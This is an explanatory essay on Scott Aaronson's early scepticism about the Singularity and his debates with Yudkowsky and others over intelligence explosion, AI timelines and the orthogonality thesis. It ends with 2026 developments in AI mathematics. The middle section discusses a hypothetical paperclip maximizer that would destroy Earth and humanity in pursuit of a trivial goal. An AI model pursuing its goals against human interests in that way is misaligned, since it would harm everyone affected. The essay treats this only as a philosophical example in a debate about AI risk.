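# Scott Aaronson's early skepticism about the Singularity and Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-risk arguments

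## What was Aaronson responding to, and how much of it did he accept?

Scott Aaronson is an American theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory any computer would need to solve a problem. He taught at MIT before moving to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016, and he writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized. Between 2008 and 2021 he argued, on the blog and in public conversations, that human-level AI (a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can) was probably centuries or more away, and that people could do little yet to make it safe. Unusually for a sceptic, he thought superhuman AI was physically possible, recommended the writings of people who feared it, and defended the best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, when others mocked him.

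The dispute was about the "Singularity", a future point at which technology, usually superhuman AI, transforms human life beyond recognition. Aaronson was mainly responding to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who meant quite different things by the word.

### Kurzweil's curves and Yudkowsky's loop

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive around 2045. By then, he argued, advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. As Aaronson described in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Kurzweil plotted transistor density, economic output, the resolution of brain scans, the cost of DNA sequencing and much else on logarithmic scales, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and then extended the lines. He allowed for setbacks such as the Great Depression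 and knew that every such curve eventually flattens, but he expected the trends to continue more or less unabated until they hit physical limits.

The first commenter under Aaronson's post objected that exponential growth does not produce a singularity, because an exponential takes infinitely long to reach infinity. Aaronson defended Kurzweil on this point. Suppose, he replied, that civilisation passes through an endless series of exponential explosions, each taking a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, say half. If the first lasts T years, the whole series lasts T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T years, so one should expect a literal singularity. Aaronson was happy to keep the word, but he thought Kurzweil's error was "one of substance", namely too much optimism about technology.

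In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, SIAI's first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it, and in February 2009 he used his posts there to start a new site, LessWrong. People interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI gathered around the two blogs and became known as the rationalists. Aaronson had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years when he wrote about Kurzweil.

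Yudkowsky did not want readers to group him with Kurzweil. In the fourth comment under the 2008 post, he referred them to "Three Schools of Singularity", his essay classifying the existing ideas (Yudkowsky, 2007). Kurzweil belongs to the Accelerating Change school, which holds that technology feeds on itself. In the strong version of this claim, technology follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school follows the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity" and held that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours would do.

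Yudkowsky put himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he traced the idea to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The argument is that intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can produce smarter ones still. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to ninety more, then eighty-one, and the process dies out after about a thousand in total. If it is 1.1, the process grows until something physical stops it. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Writers on AI risk use the term "fast takeoff" for an explosion that runs its course in hours to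 months, too quickly for people to respond.

Yudkowsky wrote that the three basic ideas support one another but that their strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds would neither speed up progress nor make it harder to foresee. In his comment to Aaronson, he complained that in Kurzweil's account self-improving AI only keeps the curve going.

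Aaronson's doubts about Kurzweil's curves don't weaken Yudkowsky's loop argument, which doesn't depend on a curve or predict a date. Aaronson had other reasons for expecting a long wait, and those apply to both men's views, but he directed the post at Kurzweil. He told Yudkowsky that he had read his main paper on AI as a global risk "with great interest", and that it deserved its own post some time.

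### What he granted in 2008 and 2009

Before giving his reasons for doubt, Aaronson listed three ethical points on which he and Kurzweil agreed. First, the badness of suffering outweighs any ennobling effect it has. Aaronson would hesitate "for about five seconds" before pressing a button that would rid the world of loneliness, disease and death but make it somewhat more banal. Second, there is nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature, which humans have done for at least 10,000 years. Third, although particular technologies might wreck civilisation, he saw better technology as the only plausible cure.

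The third point went furthest. Aaronson argued that if machines pressed for recognition of their rights with originality, humor and wit, people would have to grant it, even if the machines then quickly made humans obsolete. He thought it would then be xenophobic to keep denying that they had minds, as the philosopher John Searle would. When a commenter asked whether humans would simply hold on to power, Aaronson answered that they probably would try, and that they would be wrong to.

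In these concessions, Aaronson accepts some of Kurzweil's hopes but barely addresses Yudkowsky's fears. A machine that argues wittily for its rights is already much like a person. Yudkowsky worried about machines that were unlike people, which Aaronson did not discuss in 2008.

Aaronson accepted that the Singularity, which he called the "Rapture of the Nerds", was compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans lasted long enough. When Michael Vassar, who would soon become SIAI's president, pressed him in the comments, Aaronson restated his view that the Singularity was "far, not physically impossible".

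In 2009 Aaronson and Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation for the site Bloggingheads. Some viewers disliked Yudkowsky at once, and one wrote under Aaronson's post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) that he could almost empathise with the bullies who must have beaten Yudkowsky up as a child. Aaronson asked for an end to the insults. He then argued that for anyone who believed that the Singularity was near, and that what people do now has even a fighting chance of steering it in a predictable direction, the sensible response would be to become "really, really obsessed with the singularity", as Yudkowsky had. Aaronson believed neither premise, but he accepted that the conclusion followed from them. *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* (2025) recalls that he had found the rationalists "bizarrely, inexplicably obsessed" with AI, although in 2009 he had explained why Yudkowsky's beliefs would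 lead to that obsession.

The same viewer apologised for his harshness but still objected to Yudkowsky's air of being obviously right. That air had sometimes bothered Aaronson too, but he refused to go from "this person reminds me of a know-it-all kid" to ignoring what the person was saying, as others had often done to him. He compared Yudkowsky to someone explaining evolution to a creationist, who also sounds pushy and exasperated. Yudkowsky sounded that way because he took his own views to be about as settled as evolution. Aaronson thought they were far less settled, and the comparison excuses only Yudkowsky's tone. Still, few commentators outside the rationalist circle defended him even that far. The science journalist John Horgan, who had interviewed Yudkowsky for Bloggingheads in 2008, opened Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and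 Closet Goblins* by naming him, alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as a smart person with preposterous beliefs.

### Paperclips, and an objection from Timothy Gowers

Aaronson addressed Yudkowsky's fears directly on 25 May 2012 in *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, a post about "psychopathic killer robots". A correspondent had asked whether an AI incapable of empathy would be a psychopath, and therefore a predator. Aaronson answered that the question assumed too much similarity between machines and people. He wrote that an AI might pursue its goals in a way so foreign that no human type, not even the psychopath, would be a useful comparison.

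To illustrate this, Aaronson borrowed what he called Yudkowsky's example, the paperclip maximizer: an unimaginably intelligent machine that wants only to turn as much matter as it can into paperclips. (The example's origin is disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it to a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.) Aaronson wrote that such a machine would probably doom humanity, since it would readily destroy the Earth for its iron. But he thought "psychopath" was the wrong word for it, as it would be for a nuclear weapon, because a psychopath departs from human norms and those norms never applied to the machine. This explained Yudkowsky's interest in friendly AI, his name for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people. Aaronson presented all this with approval. He noted two disagreements: he did not think AI had a single "key", and he did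 not expect anyone to find one soon.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, objected that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist. He distinguished this from the weaker objection that the idea is outlandish, to which Aaronson could reply that logical possibility was enough. Gowers argued that only a serious lack of intelligence would stop such a being from asking itself, "Hang on, why do I care so much about paperclips?"

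Aaronson said that Gowers had found the central issue, and replied with an analogy to human drives. The machine might feel the robot equivalent of an orgasm each time it makes a paperclip. By Gowers's reasoning, every sufficiently intelligent human should decide that orgasms are a silly thing to pursue when there is so much mathematics to do. A few people do decide that and stick to it, but most seem unable to, however clever they are otherwise. A conscience would hold the machine back only if it covered humans. The machine could care about humans as much as decent humans care about fleas, and feel remorse only when it stole iron from another paperclip maximizer.

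Gowers replied that a machine driven by orgasms is human enough to compare usefully with a human, which Aaronson had said one could not do. Gowers suspected that any scenario people can imagine fails, for that very reason, as an example of a mind they cannot begin to understand, though he granted that this did not show such minds to be impossible. Aaronson conceded the point and said his machine was no harder to understand than "a human with an extremely unusual fetish". He called the difficulty a "paradox of imaginability", and said he met it whenever journalists wanted a simple mechanical picture of a quantum computer, since a machine that fitted such a picture would just be another classical computer.

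Aaronson's original answer made two claims: that a machine could be brilliant and still want something trivial, and that it would be unlike any human. The analogy defended the first claim by conceding part of the second. In response, a commenter called Nex objected that a truly intelligent machine would rewire itself to have the pleasure without the paperclips, which another commenter identified as "wireheading". Aaronson loved the idea and offered no rebuttal. The objection counts against the analogy because it applies to any machine that wants the reward, but it has much less force against a machine that wants the paperclips themselves.

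A better reply to Gowers about that second kind of machine was in print that same month. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended what he named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine with that skill can ask why it cares about paperclips, but it has to judge the answer by the goal it already has, which is making paperclips. A future self that had lost interest in them would make fewer, so by that standard changing the goal would be a mistake. Bostrom listed exceptions, including an agent that already has preferences about what its own goals should be. A person who wants to become more compassionate is like that, and perhaps Gowers was picturing such a machine.

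Bostrom's argument answers the strong objection but not the weak one. In a footnote he said that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, which leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers on AI risk defend only the possibility of unfriendly AI and then speak as though they had shown it to be likely. Some critics go further and reject the separation of intelligence from goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival and so have values built into them. That seems right about organisms, but Bostrom's point was that an artificial mind need not share an organism's history, so the argument needs a further step to apply to machines.

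Aaronson later moved part of the way towards Gowers's position. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he wrote that he had only recently realised that he rejected the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, and that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He drew the opposite lesson from the same analogy, arguing that although some people of enormous intelligence and learning care mostly about orgasms or heroin, it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He did allow that a paperclip maximizer could exist, so in Gowers's terms he now accepted the weak objection but still rejected the strong one.

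### Who are the scientific conservatives?

Aaronson made his most striking concession a year after the exchange with Gowers, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay on physics and free will (Aaronson, 2013). He noted that academics in neuroscience and related fields tended to dismiss the "Singulatarians" (his spelling) as nerds with hyperactive imaginations. He thought the dismissal was fair enough as a complaint about timescales, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to act on the worry. But he said that, as far as the laws of physics were concerned, the believers were the "scientific conservatives" and the people who called their vision a fantasy were the radicals.

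Aaronson reasoned that if the brain is a physical system that processes information, a "meat computer", as most scientists think, then with good enough technology one should be able to copy its program onto other hardware and run several copies at once. This conclusion adds nothing to the accepted picture of physics and the brain. He thought that dismissing it as "crazy and weird" was a "lazy cop-out". Someone who accepts the picture but calls uploading a fantasy has to identify what about the physical universe prevents it, and that would be a new scientific discovery.

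Aaronson spends much of the essay looking for a candidate. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on microscopic quantum details in the brain, then perhaps nobody could copy that person exactly, even in principle. Aaronson said that he remained sceptical of the idea, and offered it as something experiments might one day refute. The idea would also support doubts about uploading more than doubts about AI. In a footnote on Turing, he distinguished between simulating a particular brain and simulating "some brain-like entity" that could pass for human in conversation. The no-cloning theorem could rule out only the first, so people might still build machines far smarter than themselves even if they could never copy themselves into machines.

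## What reasons did "The Singularity Is Far" give?

Aaronson granted that the Singularity was physically possible, but in *The Singularity Is Far*, posted on 7 September 2008, he gave five reasons for not having made it his life's concern. Most are about how one researcher should use his time, and only the fifth is about how far away human-level AI might be.

### Easier questions, wrong goals and other people's work

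Aaronson's first reason, which he called the most important, was that much easier prerequisite questions to human-level AI were still open, so it made sense to work on those. He gave the same reason for not spending his life on P versus NP, the central open question of his field, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Theorists can state that question precisely and know what would settle it, but they have no idea how to proceed. Years of meeting such problems had taught Aaronson to look for an easier question that someone would probably have to answer first.

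This reason gives little guidance about when the Singularity might come. Aaronson wrote that mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but that even the greatest of their predecessors could say nothing useful about how far off the proofs were. A commenter called panefsky replied that having many smaller problems to solve first is no reason to avoid a goal, and thought the real trouble with the Singularity was the difficulty of arguing about how hard it is. Aaronson agreed that AI, like P versus NP, was "a problem so hard that we don't even know how hard it is". Anyone who believes that has no grounds for predicting either that it will come soon or that it will take centuries.

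His second reason was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to learn on the way that it was the wrong goal. He thought that the lack of a known objection counts for less the further ahead one looks, though he did not claim to know what discovery might make brain uploading look foolish. He said the same about quantum computers, his own subject. He asked whether there was any forecast of the 21st century from before 1950 that did not now seem mostly quaint. One commenter offered *Anno Domini 2000*, an 1889 novel by a former prime minister of New Zealand, in which women hold many of the highest offices, people fly in aluminium "air-cruisers" and politicians have instant messaging at their desks. One good forecast does not overturn his general point, but his argument assumes the goal is distant, so it cannot also be evidence that AI is far away.

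The third reason was comparative advantage. Aaronson thought there was little worth saying about the Singularity yet, and that others were already saying it well. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject, as a few should perhaps devote theirs to asteroid collisions, but he thought their work gave everyone else less reason to focus on it.

Robin Hanson disputed this on Overcoming Bias. In *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), he agreed that hand-coded AI looked very far off, and even that Aaronson should not be building AIs. But he expected AI to come from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. He thought this likely within about half a century, and more deserving of attention than global warming or the depletion of the Medicare trust fund. He saw a lack of people who took the possibility into account when they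 thought about poverty, ecology or despotism. He argued that study could reduce the ignorance Aaronson complained of, and that good academics avoided the subject mainly because they found it silly. Hanson added that Aaronson could do a lot of good by helping to change that perception. This reverses the argument, since a respected theorist who took the subject seriously had an advantage that SIAI's staff lacked.

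### The Doomsday Argument

Aaronson's fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which uses the number of people born so far to estimate how long humanity will last. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born to date, and that the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is small and one in 2,000 if it is large. Being born this early is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is small, so even someone who started out 99% sure of the large total should end up about 91% sure of the small one.

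Aaronson did not endorse the full calculation, but after the rebuttals, and the rebuttals to those, he was left with "a certain check on futurian optimism". He imagined civilisations all over the universe growing exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die. If a population starts with one founder and doubles each generation, 1,023 people will have lived after ten generations, 896 of them in the last three. Almost everyone would be born shortly before the end, so people who find themselves in a crowded world facing catastrophe should not be surprised. This is a reason to doubt that a glorious future is coming, though it gives no date for human-level AI.

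In the comments, Michael Vassar objected to the argument's choice of reference class, the group of which you consider yourself a random member. He pointed out that the argument does not make anyone wonder why they are not a bacterium. Advanced technology might wipe people out, or it might change them so much that they no longer belonged to the class. The argument predicts only an end to the run of people like us, and either outcome would bring that about. Some rationalists concluded that the argument may limit how long humans like us will last but cannot be evidence against a long future full of very different beings. On that reading, a near Singularity fits the argument as well as extinction does.

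Aaronson answered with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a standard universal computer can compute anything that any physical procedure can. Beings after the Singularity might think a million times faster than he did, but they would not compute anything fundamentally new. He therefore had trouble putting them in a separate class, and still had to ask why he was not one of them. Vassar replied that a class defined this way seemed to exclude many of his fellow humans while including brains the size of Jupiter. He also doubted that the future would contain many minds, since it might hold a few enormous ones instead.

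Anna Salamon, who had come to the post from Overcoming Bias, also objected that people can imitate any computer only with training and aids such as pen and paper, and that mice could probably do the same with suitable conditioning and a recording device. Aaronson conceded that his analogy between intelligence and computing power was "not all that strong", though he still suspected that only humans can take in an arbitrary program. Even if people and mice do differ in this way, that does not explain why the difference should decide whom to count. Without an explanation, the choice of class determines the argument's result.

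A commenter called Moodworves reached a similar impasse by writing the argument out with Bayes' theorem:

P(Singularity | born before it) = P(born before it | Singularity) × P(Singularity) / P(born before it)

Moodworves could not see how to define the denominator without knowing what share of pre-Singularity creatures live in worlds that later have a Singularity. The example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people avoids this problem only by assuming two possible totals and a starting probability for each.

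### A guess at gunpoint

Aaronson's fifth reason was his own limited experience of AI research. At 12 he tried to write a BASIC program that would learn from experience, pass the Turing test (converse well enough to be taken for a person) and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed football-playing robots and learned a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. At Berkeley he started in machine learning before switching to quantum computing. He had seen exciting progress in AI, but thought the field had a long way to go to match the results of a billion years of evolution. He argued that a field can be healthy without being on course to reach its ultimate goal within anyone's lifetime. If forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say that human-level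 AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

Vassar thought this came close to contradicting the argument about wrong goals. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. If distant goals tend to disappear as people approach them, it is strange to predict a thousand years of progress towards one.

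In response, Aaronson restored the phrase "with the obvious potential for black swans along the way", which he had cut from his first draft for fear of confusing people. He explained that his estimate assumed no black swan, a surprise that nobody's forecast allows for, would change the terms of the question, and he called that "far from a safe assumption". The caveat weakens the forecast a great deal, because the estimate then covers only how long AI would take if nothing unexpected happened, with no estimate of how likely the unexpected was. Yudkowsky had complained in the same thread that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge of how far off AI was, and Aaronson conceded some of that by restoring the phrase.

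William Newman offered the most concrete case for a shorter wait. He considered designing a system that learns about as well as a baby's brain, given perhaps $20 million of custom hardware. Judging roughly by the number of genes that control the brain's layout, he guessed that it would be no more complicated than the operating system Unix or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The design would need several elegant insights and a lot of tedious work, but engineers had usually delivered such systems within about ten years of the hardware becoming affordable. Newman knew of exceptions, including a problem in orbital mechanics that took centuries, but he thought they had been uncommon since the Industrial Revolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power suggested that the hardware would become affordable within the next decade. Newman saw no reason to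 expect the design to take more than a decade after that, which means it would arrive by about 2028.

The gene count is the weak step in Newman's argument, because a short recipe can take a very long search to find, and evolution had billions of years to search. Newman's better point was that engineers only had to design something that learns. Hand-coded AI looks hopeless because engineers would have to work out everything it needs to know.

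### Would the 21st century be slower than the 20th?

The comments contain one more argument about dates. Vassar observed that people who think of themselves as cautious expect this century to bring at least as much technological change as the last, yet plan for global warming and Medicare as if it would bring almost none. Aaronson agreed that this was inconsistent, but he predicted that by most measures the 21st century would see much less technological change than the 20th. He thought many aspects of civilisation were nearing the flat top of an S-shaped curve or, at worst, the falling side of a bell curve.

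Aaronson thought the life of an average American had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000. Transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in half a century, and nobody had followed up the moon landings. Even computing was slowing, because individual processor cores had almost stopped getting faster. Further gains would have to come from running many cores at once, and for many problems each added core helps less. He also believed that world oil production was at its peak, and that flying across continents might again become a luxury. He acknowledged that advances in AI or nanotechnology could make all of this irrelevant.

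Vassar called the position "highly intellectually defensible" and disputed only parts of it. He estimated that each of the last three half-centuries had brought slightly more change than the one before in rich countries, and far more in the world as a whole. He also estimated that working-age Americans spent about three-quarters of their waking hours very differently from their counterparts 50 years earlier. But he accepted that science had needed exponentially growing investment to keep progress constant, and so might slow sharply within 30 to 40 years, once there were no new populations to recruit into it. He cautiously estimated that 30 years of progress at the current pace, followed by 100 at half that pace, would bring the abilities he expected from molecular nanotechnology by the middle of the 22nd century. Someone who accepted most of Aaronson's pessimism about progress could therefore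 still arrive at a date well short of "many more centuries". Vassar himself thought collapse more likely than such a gradual slowdown.

Two items on Aaronson's list look weaker in hindsight. Oil production kept rising after 2008, and parallel computing, which he took as a sign of slowdown, turned out to suit neural networks very well, because training one consists largely of multiplications that thousands of chips can do at once. Nothing that has happened in AI affects his complaint about transport and construction.

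### The reasons against the record of 2026

In his comparison with P versus NP, Aaronson assumed that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Several people in the 2008 thread shared that worry. One asked how anybody could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without a clear idea of the basic concept, and Salamon said she had been struggling with the definition. No one has settled it since. Engineers instead relied on a great deal of technical knowledge, without a theory of intelligence. They trained large neural networks to predict text, then improved them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems whose answers a computer can check.

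The evaluation nonprofit METR doesn't need such a theory to measure the results either. It gives models tasks that skilled people have been timed on, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found it doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

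These are mostly software tasks, but human-level AI means the whole range of intellectual work. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So Aaronson's gunpoint guess has not strictly failed yet, but it would now hold only if progress stopped suddenly and lastingly. Newman's 2028 looks like a reasonable guess, although today's models are not quite the learner he described, because they learn from far more text than any child hears.

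When asked in 2008 how anyone would recognise greater-than-human intelligence, Aaronson also suggested a test: "being able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 1 second or less". The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through four separate checks and found no errors.

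The proof took months, so it does not meet Aaronson's mark of one second. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, also stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude extensively throughout. People might have been able to solve the problem unaided. Alessandro Masullo had been circulating a draft proof of some 900 pages, written without AI, for months before the announcement, although Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release. However, Newman told Aaronson in 2008 that one second was a much higher bar than necessary. He thought machines ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would be enough to justify the word "singularity".

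Starting with an easier question has held up well as advice to mathematicians. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. Three days after his announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Aaronson explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had regarded this problem as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP itself is still open. Aaronson did not foresee how quickly the easier questions would be solved, or that the answers could arrive before anyone understood them. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, he wrote in *The Mathocalypse*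 (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

He was right, too, that even the best experts cannot judge how far away a breakthrough is. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether a proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

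## What did Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2009?

Aaronson and Yudkowsky had made many of their 2009 arguments a year earlier, in the comments under *The Singularity Is Far*. Yudkowsky agreed that Kurzweil could not date the arrival of AI, because it depended on fundamental breakthroughs whose timing can't be predicted from Moore's law. But he thought the same ignorance meant Aaronson couldn't justify his guess of centuries or millennia. Aaronson, he wrote, was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". Yudkowsky argued that AI will feel very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and that people mistake this feeling for information about how long it will take. Physicists can be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because they know what it takes, but he thought nobody understood AI well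 enough to make a similar claim about it.

Yudkowsky cited history, writing that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years off and when they were five years off. Aaronson replied that he had only a probabilistic guess, and that he doubted the atomic example. He said physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible, but only, as Niels Bohr put it, by turning a whole country into a uranium factory. They didn't know that the United States would enter the war and do it. Aaronson asked his readers for help with the flight example, noting only that many people besides the Wright brothers had been working on it.

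The historical dates support Yudkowsky's side. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Five years before that reactor, nobody knew that fission existed, and Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933. Aaronson's account fits only the period after the discovery. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Both examples are successes, but Yudkowsky was claiming only that impressions of how far off a technology is carry little information. Fusion power, a possible counterexample, supports that claim too, because it has looked a few decades away since the 1950s.

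### One key or a million

Aaronson suspected that most of the disagreement lay in the phrase "AI's key". He thought AI was more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors with more little keys behind them, which he said made it so difficult. He admitted that someone might find the key next year, but said that Russia or China might also take over the world by then, or a message might arrive from extraterrestrials, and he had no idea how to assign probabilities to such things. All he could do was work on what seemed interesting or important and watch for new developments.

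The timing of AI depends less on the number of keys than Aaronson supposed. William Newman also thought that AI needed more than one key, but he still estimated a date of about 2028. A million small problems would take centuries only if each needed its own solution and people had to find most of those solutions one after another.

The dispute resumed in May 2012 under Aaronson's post on killer robots, where a reader called Grognor protested that Yudkowsky didn't believe in a single key either. Aaronson pointed to one of Yudkowsky's blog comments and said that Yudkowsky's other writings seemed consistent with it. A commenter who claimed to have read everything Yudkowsky had written answered that "key" was shorthand for all the insights that general AI would require. Someone else quoted "What I Think, If Not Why", a post from Yudkowsky's late-2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky writes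 that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights."

The readers were right about the wording, since Yudkowsky wrote of insights in the plural and used the word "breakthroughs" even in his 2008 comment to Aaronson. But the quotation supports Aaronson on what he cared about, which was where progress would come from. He traced the idea of a single key to two founders of the field, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and thought it had led them to disdain statistical methods. Those methods depend on huge processing power and gigantic bodies of text, such as the web, at least as much as on "eureka" moments. Aaronson wrote that the evidence grew every year that the people looking for a single key were "on the wrong side of history".

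That was a good call. A few months later, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the deep-learning boom, and the language models that followed learned from the web. But Aaronson drew no conclusion about dates from it, and later the same day he told another commenter that he fully stood by the opinions in "The Singularity Is Far". One reader in the thread, who agreed there was no single key, expected machines to equal humans in 500 years and remembered Aaronson's own estimate as 5,000.

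### Ten decades or thousands of years

The Bloggingheads conversation, which appeared in August 2009, was about half on AI and half on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky expected AI to take one to ten decades. Aaronson said that, for all he knew, it might take thousands of years, and he repeated this when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

Commenters on Aaronson's blog were divided over the estimate. One, "null", could not believe that matching human intelligence would take more than a thousand years. Nature needed billions of years to produce flight, he argued, and jets now outfly every bird, although a bird is far more complex. He asked what human intelligence does that computers were unlikely to do in the next 20 years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." The quip was fair, but it was also one of the few dated forecasts he made in these years, and it was wrong,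 because language models could easily write such comments by the early 2020s.

Another commenter, Job, thought that even thousands of years was too low an estimate. Job argued that an intelligent being alone in a room could not deduce everything about the universe, so a superhuman AI would still have to test its ideas in the world, which takes time. This is a reason to expect slower progress after human-level AI arrives, but it has little bearing on when it will arrive, since people also learn by experiment and a machine could match them without deducing everything.

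Bram Cohen, the programmer who invented BitTorrent, made a version of Aaronson's million-keys argument. The speakers had discussed how far engineers were from matching an ant, and Cohen suspected that understanding an ant meant learning a long list of clever heuristics, with few deep general concepts behind them. In his own engineering work, the right answer had always been specific techniques that he tuned by hand, never a general system. But he also guessed that the gap between a frog's brain and a human's was not very large. If so, most of the work is in matching the frog's brain, and the field could look hopelessly far from human intelligence until shortly before reaching it.

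### Values, and nine people in a basement

About 27 minutes into their conversation, they discussed whether a designer could determine what a machine values. Yudkowsky asked why anyone who assumed a machine could hold one value stably should also assume that other values would arise beyond the designer's control. Aaronson answered that humans work this way.

That answer was weak, since Yudkowsky's point was that machines need not work like humans. A LessWrong reader gave a better one, arguing that genes have only limited control over a brain that largely organises itself, so evolution could not specify values in detail. Instead it built in crude signals such as pain and guilt, and a capacity to absorb the rest from other people. Engineers who grew machine minds from a simple starting state, as they do with neural networks, would face the same difficulty and might use the same remedy. Developers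 of language models now do something similar, since a network picks up many human attitudes from the text it learns to predict, before anyone rewards it for good behaviour. The reader's account supports Aaronson's suspicion that values would come from outside the designer's plan. But it gives little reason to expect such a machine to be safe, because a machine that absorbs its values from its surroundings may absorb bad ones.

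Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that a very small group, nine people in a basement, might create friendly AI by themselves. Aaronson's best objection was that science does not progress that way, so he did not expect this advance to happen that way either. A LessWrong reader agreed, arguing that if friendly AI required mathematics well beyond what already existed, an isolated team had almost no hope, because mathematical progress is a worldwide effort. The reader concluded that such a team could succeed only if the rest of the world had already done most of the work.

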